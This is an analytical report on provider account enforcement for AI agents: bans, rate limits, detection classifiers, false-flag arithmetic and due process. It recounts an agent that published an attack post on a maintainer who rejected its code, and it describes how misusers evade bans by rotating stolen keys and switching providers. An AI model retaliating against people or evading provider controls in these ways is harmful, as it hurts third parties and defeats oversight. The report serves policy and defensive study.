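# Account bans, rate limits and plan restrictions by AI model providers: how well they curb risky agent use and how fair they are

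## What a model provider can control when others run the agent

Model providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run large language models on their own servers and offer paid or free access to them. Customers reach a model through an app, a subscription or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Some of that software is agents, programs in which the model chooses and carries out actions with tools over many steps, such as searching files, running commands or sending email. The person or firm that sets up an agent is its operator. Operators often use an agent framework such as OpenClaw, which runs on the user's machine and calls a model for each step.

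When others build and run an agent, the model provider cannot switch off the computer it runs on, but it can refuse to answer the agent's requests. Account enforcement covers everything a provider does to an account using that power, from warnings, slower service and identity checks to suspensions and bans. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026.

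The idea of using this power for safety goes back at least to 2023, when *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed restricting particular users as one way to deal with dangers that appear after a model's release. The other tools it proposed included limits on how often a model can be used, on its features and on its uses, as well as full shutdown. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, which makes early agent programs practical. Someone then uses them to destabilise a small country's government, and the company restores the cap for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency services.

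### From the user's machine to the model and back

When a user asks an agent on her laptop to find an unpaid invoice and write to the client, the framework sends the provider her instruction, a credential, and a list of tools with the inputs each one expects. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance a search of the invoice folder. The framework runs the search and sends a second request with the original instruction, the model's reply and the search result. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, refuses or reaches a length limit. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop. Anthropic receives the description of a customer's own tool and whatever result the customer's software returns, but never the tool's code.

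Each step therefore needs a new reply from the model, and the provider can stop the run by withholding one. It cannot undo a step the framework has already taken, such as sending an email. The provider has more control over tools that run on its own servers, because it can stop the action itself. At Anthropic, these include web search, page fetching and code execution. But Anthropic says most tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run.

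Many firms buy access to a model through a cloud company instead of directly from its developer. On Amazon Bedrock, where AWS resells models from several developers, AWS deals with the customer and holds much of the evidence of any misuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores and processes any traffic it retains for abuse checks and does not share it with the model's developer. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the customer for an explanation, and it may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or does not reply.

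That division of labour has already shifted once. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use Anthropic's newest models only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days. AWS's *Data retention* now lists that sharing mode as a legacy option, and AWS staff do the human review that some developers require as a condition of access. But Anthropic processes the data itself on Microsoft Foundry and on one of two Google Cloud versions, according to its *API and data retention*. Whether a model's developer can examine a suspicious customer therefore depends on how that customer gets access to the model.

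### Keys, logins and organisation accounts

A provider cuts access by refusing a credential. An API key is a secret string that software sends with each request so that the provider can bill the right account. With a subscription login, the user signs in to a monthly plan and the software stores a token as proof. Both can belong to an organisation account, which may contain many people, projects and keys. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern models in use, Ansari (2026) finds that the large providers can control access by organisation, project or individual key. Revoking one key stops the software that depends on it without interrupting colleagues, whereas closing the organisation account cuts off everyone in it.

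The framework keeps these credentials on the operator's side. OpenClaw's *Authentication* describes how to set up an API key, a subscription login or access through AWS, and how to keep credentials for several providers. If a provider returns a rate-limit error, OpenClaw can retry with the next key on the operator's list, but it does not switch keys after other errors. Deleting a key from OpenClaw leaves it valid at the provider, so an operator who fears a key was stolen must also revoke it there.

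Thousands of people can use a model through a single API key. A firm that builds a product on a model normally sends all its users' requests under its own account, and the provider cannot tell users apart unless the firm labels their requests. Company gateways have the same effect for staff. Anthropic's *LLM gateway* describes a setup in which the provider key stays on the company's server and developers hold only gateway credentials.

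OpenAI's remedy is a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user that the operator attaches to requests. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious activity passes a threshold and the operator has sent no identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation from the models concerned. If the operator has sent them, OpenAI may cut off only the one user, after human review and warnings. Intermediaries can pass the code along, and Vercel's *Safety identifiers* explains how to do so through the company's gateway. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. Their effectiveness also depends on the operator's sign-up process, since a blocked person who can open a second account with the operator gets a second code. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI asks operators to prevent this.

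### What the provider sees

The provider knows a good deal about the account. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists, among other data, the user's name, email address, phone number, payment information, inputs and outputs. Any server also receives the network address a request comes from, which gives a rough location unless the user hides it.

A provider can learn more from an agent's requests than from a chat, because the framework sends the results of earlier steps with each new request. The provider can read the file the agent opened and the error message a command produced. But it cannot see the machine itself, so it has no independent way to check whether the framework omitted or altered part of a result. It also does not see the steps that the operator sends to a competitor's model, so an operator who splits a task between two providers shows each of them only part of it.

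Zero data retention also limits what a provider can see. Under such an agreement, which providers grant to approved business customers, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after it has answered, though its automated checks still run. Under Anthropic's retention rules, the company still keeps the results of its safety classifiers (programs that score traffic for signs of misuse) and may keep the content of a flagged session for up to two years. The provider can't later review traffic that was not flagged. Some serious misuse shows up only across many interactions, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction alone.

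That gap matters more with agents, because an agent can split an attack into many small tasks that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse spread over several sessions and accounts, and cases in which attackers had stolen a business customer's credentials. Such theft is hard to notice without a record of the customer's normal traffic.

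In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. OpenAI said in August that it could protect its most advanced models without such a rule, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies at the time. Both companies have since moved towards storage that the customer controls and software searches for patterns. OpenAI receives a limited signal about the type and severity of the activity and can act on it, whereas Anthropic's version sends the flags straight to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic's approach protects a bank's confidential files and works well against someone who has stolen the bank's key, but it is weaker when the customer is the one misusing the model. Automatic checks still apply in that case, as Anthropic's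 *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers and enforcement cover all traffic, including that of customers with temporary permission to use these models under zero retention.

None of these controls apply to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission or knowledge. Requests stay on the user's hardware or rented server, so the developer has no account to close and no traffic to inspect. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their proposal because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

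### The sanctions, from mildest to most severe

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". It applies to people who use the company's apps, API developers, customers of cloud resellers and the end users of products built on the model. The policy also distinguishes sanctions from ordinary refusals, so a user who runs into a real-time block has not necessarily broken a rule. OpenAI has a similar range of sanctions, with more steps between the warning and the ban. The table combines both companies' measures with those that AWS and other sources describe.

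| Sanction | Effect on the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None yet | OpenAI emails an organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk |
| Held or refused reply | One step waits or fails | OpenAI delays an answer while it runs further checks |
| Tighter rate limit (a cap on requests or tokens, the word fragments by which providers meter text) | Steps come more slowly | Anthropic may throttle an account it suspects |
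| Restriction of a plan, feature or model | The agent loses a tool, a model or a cheap way to pay | OpenAI ends an organisation's access to GPT-5 if risky requests continue, usually after seven days |
| Identity check | Work may wait until the account holder shows documents | Ansari notes that Anthropic collects identity documents in defined circumstances |
| Block on one end user | That person's requests fail; the operator's other users carry on | OpenAI blocks a safety identifier |
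| Suspension | The account's requests fail for a time | AWS suspends a customer who does not answer its questions |
| Ban | Requests fail for good unless the provider reverses the decision | Anthropic terminates access |

The order is approximate, because a broader sanction does not always last longer. OpenAI's limit on an organisation for suspicious cybersecurity work can end after seven days, but OpenAI says in its documentation on biology and chemistry risks that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". A block on one person may therefore last longer than a limit on a whole organisation.

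Providers can also take measures against the model itself, which affect every customer. In a survey answer quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI said it could roll back a model worldwide and restrict tool use or throttle capabilities in an emergency. Account enforcement is attractive partly because it spares other customers that disruption.

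### Three purposes in one count

Providers use the same sanctions for three purposes. They try to prevent harm, such as fraud, malware or weapons work. They protect their computing capacity and revenue, for instance against stolen credit cards or heavy use on a flat-fee plan. They also follow regional or legal limits on whom they may serve. Ansari observes that rate limits already serve for billing, preventing abuse and allocating capacity.

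Anthropic's policy covers all three purposes in one list, under the heading "Do Not Abuse Our Platform". The list forbids coordinating malicious activity across accounts, evading payment, giving access to people in unsupported regions, and unauthorised resale. A reseller network, which pools many accounts and sells access through them without permission, can deprive the provider of revenue, carry traffic from unsupported regions and hide individual misusers behind shared logins, so closing its accounts may serve all three purposes at once.

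Anthropic's published ban totals are not broken down by reason. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three reasons: repeated policy violations, an account created from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service. Over three half-years, the company's count went from 690,000 to 1.45 million to 11.4 million. The first two totals may not measure the same thing. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the source of the first, mentioned only Usage Policy violations as grounds for action, but by the January 2026 edition the stated grounds also included the terms of service and the regional rules. The last two totals share a definition, and the nearly eightfold rise between them could reflect more dangerous use, a campaign against resellers, mass sign-ups from closed regions or better detection. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the total how many of the 11.4 million bans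 concerned a risk to anyone.

### Two tests: effectiveness and fairness

A sanction is effective to the extent that it prevents harm after users adapt to it. Suppose a provider bans 100 accounts that belong to criminals. Fifty of the owners get back in through a new or borrowed account (replacement), and thirty switch to another provider or an open-weight model that serves them equally well (displacement). The provider can report 100 bans, but only twenty people have lost the capability. The other eighty may have lost time and money, which can also matter if an attack was under way.

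A provider's ability to cut off access is therefore a poor guide to how much doing so achieves. Ansari found that fifteen of twenty mechanisms for governing deployed models already have a commercial basis, among them access control, rate limits and termination. He then rated each against twelve types of adversary, from a weak end user to a state-level deployer. The power to throttle, suspend or terminate applied to nine of the twelve, and he judged it adequate against two, partly adequate against five and inadequate against two. These ratings are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements of harm.

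The second test is fairness, meaning fair procedure (due process) by a private company. It has five elements: users can know the rules in advance; the provider notifies them when it acts; it gives reasons specific enough to answer; the sanction is proportionate to the violation and to the strength of the evidence; and someone with the power to reverse the decision actually reviews it.

It is open to dispute whether a company owes its customers any of this. A business may generally choose whom it serves, within the law and its contracts. A detailed explanation can also show attackers which signal exposed them, and advance notice gives them time to finish the attack. These are serious objections to warning a suspected malware author before cutting off access, but much weaker objections to telling a small firm afterwards which of its users caused the trouble.

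The argument that providers owe customers a duty starts from customers' dependence on them. O'Brien and colleagues expected customers to come to rely on deployed models, so they recommended targeted restrictions and contracts that set expectations early. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information* complains that the company invites businesses to store data and prepay for credits, then bans organisations without warning, leaving them with neither. One angry post cannot establish how often that happens, but the loss it describes is much more serious than the inconvenience of finding another supplier.

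The provider writes the rules, looks for violations, decides the case and has a commercial interest in some of the outcomes. It also acts on uncertain evidence. An older version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* provided for sanctions "if we learn that you have violated" the rules; the current one requires only that the company "suspect that you may have". OpenAI accepts that its cybersecurity checks will occasionally flag legitimate research and defensive work. Acting on suspicion can be right when the possible harm is grave and delay would be dangerous. But it makes giving reasons and offering a review more important, because they let an innocent customer get a mistake corrected. The case for acting first and explaining later is much weaker when a sanction protects only revenue.

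## How misuse is detected and tied to an account

Detection usually starts with a classifier. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude prompted or trained to recognise particular types of violation. Several can run on one conversation at once. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, Anthropic can steer the model's answer with added instructions or stop it altogether. Neither step affects the account; warnings and bans come later, after the company has investigated a pattern of violations.

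The classifier scores individual exchanges, and the scores accumulate for each account. The provider then looks for other accounts that belong to the same people, has a member of staff review the evidence, and imposes a sanction. In practice, providers often skip a step or change the order.

A single high score is poor evidence for a ban, particularly against an agent, because agents send many requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 10,000. If the errors are independent, an agent that makes 10,000 harmless requests a month has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.4% chance of five or more. So it makes sense to wait for several flags, as OpenAI does when it warns or cuts off an organisation only after several high-risk scores. But errors are often not independent. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, does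 work that resembles a real intrusion every day, and each further false flag makes the mistaken case against her look stronger.

Anthropic's investigators also look for misuse that the classifiers miss. They compare an account's activity with typical usage, check it against outside reports, and monitor social media and hacker forums. A blocked request can also prompt an investigation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which a classifier blocked every exchange related to a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Because the application named a military research institute, staff investigated further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists.

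### Harm that no single exchange reveals

When someone misuses a chatbot, its answer often contains the harmful material itself, such as a recipe for a poison, while a step taken by an agent may be only a click. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site's design or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The click looks the same in both cases, and a classifier that reduces each exchange to one number loses the context that would distinguish them.

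When Anthropic released a version of Claude that can operate a computer, it built a two-stage system to detect misuse. A model first condenses each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens on the user's intent and any real-world result. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and produces a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to typical exchanges. Staff read the report, check the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, and decide whether to act. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically covered.

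Anthropic staff rated 96% of the single-exchange summaries accurate enough to judge harm. This figure measures whether a summary matches the exchange, which is easier than judging whether the account holder did something wrong. Sumers and colleagues say staff found the reports on whole accounts highly reliable, but they publish no error rate for them.

Some patterns show up only across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights "grounded in real data and supported by complete and transparent reasoning". Honest analysts might write something similar. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It concluded that rival developers were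 collecting Claude's answers to train their own models.

The September 2026 report contains similar cases with more obvious victims. A China-based studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and the personas talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. In another case, a buyer used Claude to get around European export controls for Russian customers, some of them in the defence industry. He asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic says each request seemed mundane on its own.

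### Which accounts belong together

To find a pattern across accounts, the provider has to work out which ones the same people control. In the data-analyst case, Anthropic relied on shared payment methods, coordinated timing, internet addresses and request metadata (the technical details that software sends with a prompt). It traced some accounts to a Chinese developer by matching the metadata to the public profiles of senior staff there. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped confirm some of the findings.

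These signals differ a lot in strength. Anthropic linked two surveillance operations partly because both had used the same commercial VPN server. A VPN hides a user's own address behind one that many strangers may share, so this kind of match justifies little more than further investigation. A shared payment card is stronger evidence, though a consultant may pay for several clients' accounts with one card. The evidence becomes convincing when several independent signals agree.

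Even when a provider traces misuse to the right account, the account holder may not be the person responsible. In one series of break-ins, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In the provider's records, the attacks came from the company's account. Banning the account would have stopped the attackers from using the key, but it would also have punished the company whose key was stolen.

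### How many flags are right

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches a large population for something rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Human reviewers then check every flag, upholding 95% of those on malicious accounts and 5% of those on innocent ones.

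| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| Upheld by reviewers | 8,550 | about 5,000 | 63% |

The detector wrongly flags only one innocent account in a thousand, but there are so many innocent accounts that false flags outnumber correct ones by eleven to one. If the provider bans every account whose flag the reviewers uphold, it bans about 5,000 innocent account holders and misses 1,450 malicious ones.

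The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the malicious share of all accounts, *d* the share of malicious accounts that the detector catches, and *w* the share of innocent accounts that it wrongly flags. Then:

Share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

The same formula can include review if we multiply *d* by the share of flags on malicious accounts that reviewers uphold (0.95) and *w* by the share of flags on innocent accounts that they uphold (0.05).

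By the same formula, cutting false flags raises the share of correct flags far more than catching more malicious accounts does. If the detector caught every malicious account instead of 90%, that share would rise only from 8% to 9% before review. Cutting the false-flag rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to 47% before review and 94% after. Linking accounts before judging them helps even more, because it narrows the search to a smaller, more suspicious group. If one in ten accounts in a group is malicious, for instance because they all share servers with a known criminal, the original detector's flags are correct 99% of the time before review.

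The example probably overstates how accurate reviewers would be, since it assumes they clear 95% of the innocent accounts the detector has flagged. A transcript that misled the detector because it really does look incriminating may mislead a person as well. Reviewing 109,000 flags at ten minutes each would also keep about ten people busy for a year. A provider under pressure could cut the time per case or ban some accounts without review, and either would bring the final figure closer to 8%.

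A rate of 63% may well be good enough to justify a short pause while someone checks a possible weapons project. But if providers permanently closed accounts on that basis, more than a third of the people banned would have done nothing wrong.

### What 832 banned accounts can and cannot show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) contains the most detailed public data on detected misuse. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers wrote a summary of what each account did and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

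Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 account holders, 560 (67.3%) used the model to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Those 54 had the highest average risk score, 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but people who used only the chat interface scored about as high as those who used only the agent.

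The risk score is the sum of the threat the person seems to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues added these parts instead of multiplying them so that a case would still score when one was missing. For example, an inexperienced user who means no harm but accidentally produces a working computer worm still gets points. Adding the parts is sensible for deciding what to investigate, but it makes a high score weak evidence of guilt. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to look for the techniques associated with high scores, including extracting stored passwords and logging in to other machines remotely. Hired penetration testers also use both of these techniques.

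Because the sample contains only banned accounts, it cannot be used to estimate how common misuse is or what share of the people who ask for such help are criminals. It also cannot be used to identify wrongful bans, since a security researcher whom Anthropic banned by mistake would be counted as an attacker. The 832 accounts are not a random sample of bans either, because Guru and colleagues picked accounts with enough detail to classify. The high share of Claude Code may partly reflect that a coding agent leaves a fuller record than a short chat.

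The 6.5% figure is especially hard to interpret. Attackers may rarely use Claude inside a victim's network, or they may do so in ways Anthropic does not detect. Someone who writes malware with Claude and runs the break-in with another company's model would count only as a malware writer. AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations described in the September report, but Anthropic chose those cases because they were the most notable and novel, so they are weak evidence about the typical attacker.

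The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also point to more requests to find user accounts on a network and to extract data automatically, which supports their view that attackers' use of AI is changing but does not show by how much.

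### When intent stays unclear

Password-stealing malware has few innocent uses outside security work. Misuse is harder to identify in biology, because the same experiment can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Three of the five biology cases in Anthropic's September report show how this affects enforcement.

One case involved orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. A customer used Claude to write a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory, from the central hypothesis to dosing and statistics, in about an hour. The project aimed to find viral genes that disable one of the body's defences, and to confirm in mice that deleting such a gene weakens the virus. That knowledge would be as useful for keeping or strengthening the gene's effect as for making a harmless vaccine strain. The classifier let the application through because it was about weakening the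 virus.

The account had other suspicious features. It was created with a random email address shortly before use, and its logins came from servers that a banned group of accounts had also used. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. These signals helped identify the reseller but not the scientist's purpose. Banning the account also cut off the other customers, whatever they were working on.

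In the venom case, a researcher built an atlas of toxins from venomous animals and a program to optimise them. The stated goal was new medicines such as painkillers, but the atlas also covered toxins that cause paralysis, and some possible products derive from export-controlled toxins. In the toxin case, a researcher redesigned several toxins by computer for a national research programme, including part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. The researcher told Claude to describe these two vaguely in progress reports, which could have been an attempt to conceal the work or to protect unpublished research.

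The classifier hardly interfered with either project, and Anthropic says it was working as designed. The classifier is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these scientists were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic says that it does not claim the scientists intended harm, and that it banned the venom and toxin accounts because they had evaded its regional restrictions.

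Location is a practical reason to act against an account because a provider can gather evidence about where a user is, and the user can respond to it. Nobody can prove from a chat log what a toxicologist will do with a molecule in five years. But a user's location has little to do with the danger of the work. A scientist in a permitted country could have done the same work without breaking the regional rule, while a botanist doing harmless work in a closed region would have broken it. If Anthropic was really worried about the biology, the rule let it act without deciding whether the biology was acceptable.

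Outsiders can easily misread such cases. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips reported for CNN that a 30-day search had found about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity". But Anthropic, which had searched activity linked to hostile states' institutions, described most of the 35 as ordinary civilian science and only some as having notable potential for misuse. The company concludes that classifiers alone cannot settle such cases and that it needs to know more about its users.

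### When an outsider reports harm

These methods all depend on what the provider can see in its own traffic. Sometimes the victim of a harmful agent is the first to notice it, and may not know who runs it. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it, the agent published an 1,100-word attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog, The Shamblog, he called the agent "untraceable" and asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether it was theirs.

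The operator eventually came forward anonymously, but nobody has verified their story. According to Shambaugh's follow-up in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator had used models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh put the odds that it had acted without instructions at 75%.

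The published text would have been a provider's best lead for finding the account. When an agent posts an article, a model has normally written the text in one of its replies, so that model's provider would have a nearly identical copy for as long as it stores outputs. Searching outputs from around the time of publication for a distinctive sentence could lead to the account, even if the victim knew nothing about the operator. The provider could then act without telling the victim who the operator was. It could also check the complaint against its own records, which matters because people might file false reports to get a rival cut off.

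Such a search can fail for several reasons. The victim may not know which provider to ask, and with an operator like MJ Rathbun's, the company whose model produced the offending step may have seen nothing else suspicious. If the customer has zero data retention, the provider has no stored text to search. If the account belongs to a firm with thousands of users, the provider also needs that firm's help to identify the user. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises such firms to store a user ID with every request, but lets them decide whether to pass the IDs on to Anthropic.

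Providers exchange leads. In the dating-app case, Anthropic notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. A similar arrangement for victims' reports would let someone like Shambaugh complain once instead of guessing which provider to contact. Anthropic's 2025 description of its safeguards lists industry reports and hacker forums among its sources, but doesn't mention searches made at a victim's request.

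Identifying the user may not be enough either. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in a California court, concerns a man who used ChatGPT, not an agent, to produce fake psychological reports about his former girlfriend. It alleges that an automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and that OpenAI deactivated it. He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the ban the same day, saying it had carefully reviewed the account. The next day it restored his access and apologised for a mistake.

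In November, the woman sent OpenAI his name and email address, described the harassment and asked for a permanent ban. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling". According to the complaint, she never heard from it again, and the man went on to threaten her. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats.

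These are one side's allegations, and the woman has not seen the man's chat logs. The arrest does not prove that the original ban was right, though her lawyers argue it does, because a man can make bomb threats without having asked ChatGPT about weapons of mass destruction. They also say the reviewer who restored the account could see alarming conversation titles, including "Violence list expansion", but their evidence is a screenshot from late September, four weeks after the review. OpenAI may have been right that the weapons flag was false.

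OpenAI's handling of the November report is harder to excuse, if the report has been described accurately. The report included a name, an email address and a description of conduct that OpenAI's rules prohibit, so the company did not have to search for an unknown user. In April 2026, when lawyers were handling the dispute, OpenAI agreed to suspend the account, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*. A judge then said the account would stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

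## What revoking access and limiting traffic can stop

When a provider cuts off an account, it changes a record on its own servers and sends nothing to the operator's machine. The cutoff affects the agent only when it next requests a reply. In Claude Code, that request fails with a 401, the standard web code for a rejected login. According to Anthropic, the error can mean that the credential, the organisation or the account behind it is no longer valid. OpenAI returns the same code for a deleted or deactivated key.

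An agent that loses access stops at its next request to the model. That may come within seconds, or much later if the agent has just started a two-hour software build. Commands it has already received still run. For example, when a connection fails partway through a reply, Claude Code runs the tool calls the model had finished writing. It does not repeat the request, because that could run the same command twice.

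How much a revocation stops also depends on whether the operator has other accounts or keys. Anthropic tells users whose account is on hold that they can keep working with another account or API key that the hold does not affect. Some operators use a script to supply the key, and after a 401 error Claude Code reruns the script and retries with the key it returns. This helps firms that change their keys every night, but if the script draws on a pool of keys, it could also replace a revoked one without anybody noticing.

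A framework can also fall back to a different company's model, send it the whole conversation and continue from the same step, so the first provider stops only its own part in the work.

### What keeps running without the model

A ban stops work that the model does itself but does much less about a tool the model has already built. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local hardware with local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the software, but acknowledged that the ban did not affect the deployed system.

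A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. After a test launch apparently failed, its members returned within hours to ask Claude why. A ban takes away that kind of help, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

Break-ins leave behind more that a ban cannot stop. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild any that was detected. Each round needs a model, so a ban interrupts the work, at least until the group connects another one. The copies already on victims' computers keep working. The group also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage. Such jobs keep running after a ban as long as they make no calls to the banned account. Another attacker hid a backdoor in a victim's website and tampered with the backups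 so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

Only the victims can close these openings, so after banning an account for hacking, a provider may help most by telling them what it saw.

### A fast stop and a half-finished job

These attacks move quickly. In one break-in that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. At another company, they were stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. An account suspension the next morning would have come too late to stop either attack.

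But an abrupt stop can harm an innocent operator. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database. It has copied half of them and deleted those originals when the model's replies stop. The shop's website can now find only half its customers, and the framework cannot finish the job because the model was deciding each step. A person has to work out from the logs where the agent stopped and repair the rest by hand.

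The choice can be put as a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the account really is being misused, *H* the harm that an immediate stop would prevent compared with waiting for review, and *D* the damage to an innocent customer. Stopping at once is worthwhile when:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*

In the earlier hypothetical detector, only 8% of flags were right before review. At that rate, *H* has to be more than eleven times *D*. A possible theft of millions of payment records may meet that threshold, but a suspected breach of the resale rules almost never will, because another day of reselling costs the provider little. Holding the agent's next reply for a few minutes while a staff member reviews the case greatly lowers *D* and still interrupts the attack.

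The provider usually cannot estimate *D*, because it does not know whether a task can safely pause. Operators can reduce the damage by having agents make changes that either complete or leave the old state untouched, and by keeping a second provider ready. However, criminals can use the same kind of backup to keep operating after a justified ban.

### When the key belongs to someone else

ShinyHunters is a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. During several break-ins, suspected affiliates also took the victims' AI keys. One was the key mentioned earlier, which attackers used for about three weeks. Anthropic says that in that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity company and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also worked on his online shop for stolen payment cards.

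Attackers can sell a stolen key, but they also benefit from using it themselves, because the owner pays for the computing and appears responsible for the activity. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems and that these attackers did not compromise its own.

Revoking such a key cuts off its owner too. Customer-service software that depends on it stops working, possibly before anyone at the company has heard of the theft. The owner can limit the disruption by creating a second key, moving its software over and then cancelling the first. A well-organized firm can do this in minutes, but one that has copied the key into dozens of programs may need days, and the thief can keep attacking other people in the meantime.

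During a live attack, the provider should probably cancel the key immediately. If the organisation account stays open, the owner's loss is limited because they can create a new key and recover. Closing the whole account prevents this recovery and adds little protection if only one key has leaked.

Owners have to remove malware from their computer before they replace a stolen credential, because the malware can steal the new one too. Anthropic found websites that posed as cheap AI services and persuaded visitors to install a program that stole their logins. When a victim's account was reset, the program sent the new session to the thief as well. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, relayed a warning in *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) about malware that copies logged-in sessions and uses up the owners' quotas.

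Revoking one key does not stop an attacker who has many. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. His software searched public software packages for exposed keys, tested them and rotated his requests among those that worked, so his traffic blended in with each owner's.

### How rate limits work

A rate limit slows an account without closing it. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets separate caps for API customers on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and a cap on monthly spending. The table gives the standard figures in November 2026. The per-minute caps are for Claude Opus 5.5, and the spending cap covers all models together.

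| Tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 2 million | 400,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 5 million | 1 million | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 10 million | 2 million | $200,000 |

The per-minute caps work like a bucket that refills at a steady rate. Each request draws from the bucket, and the provider refuses requests while it is empty. A provider may enforce a cap of 60 requests a minute as one a second, so a sudden burst can fail even when the total for the minute is under the cap.

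For most models, input that the provider has recently processed and stored does not count toward the limit on input tokens per minute. This helps agents in particular, because they resend the same growing conversation at every step. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million a minute if 80% of them are stored.

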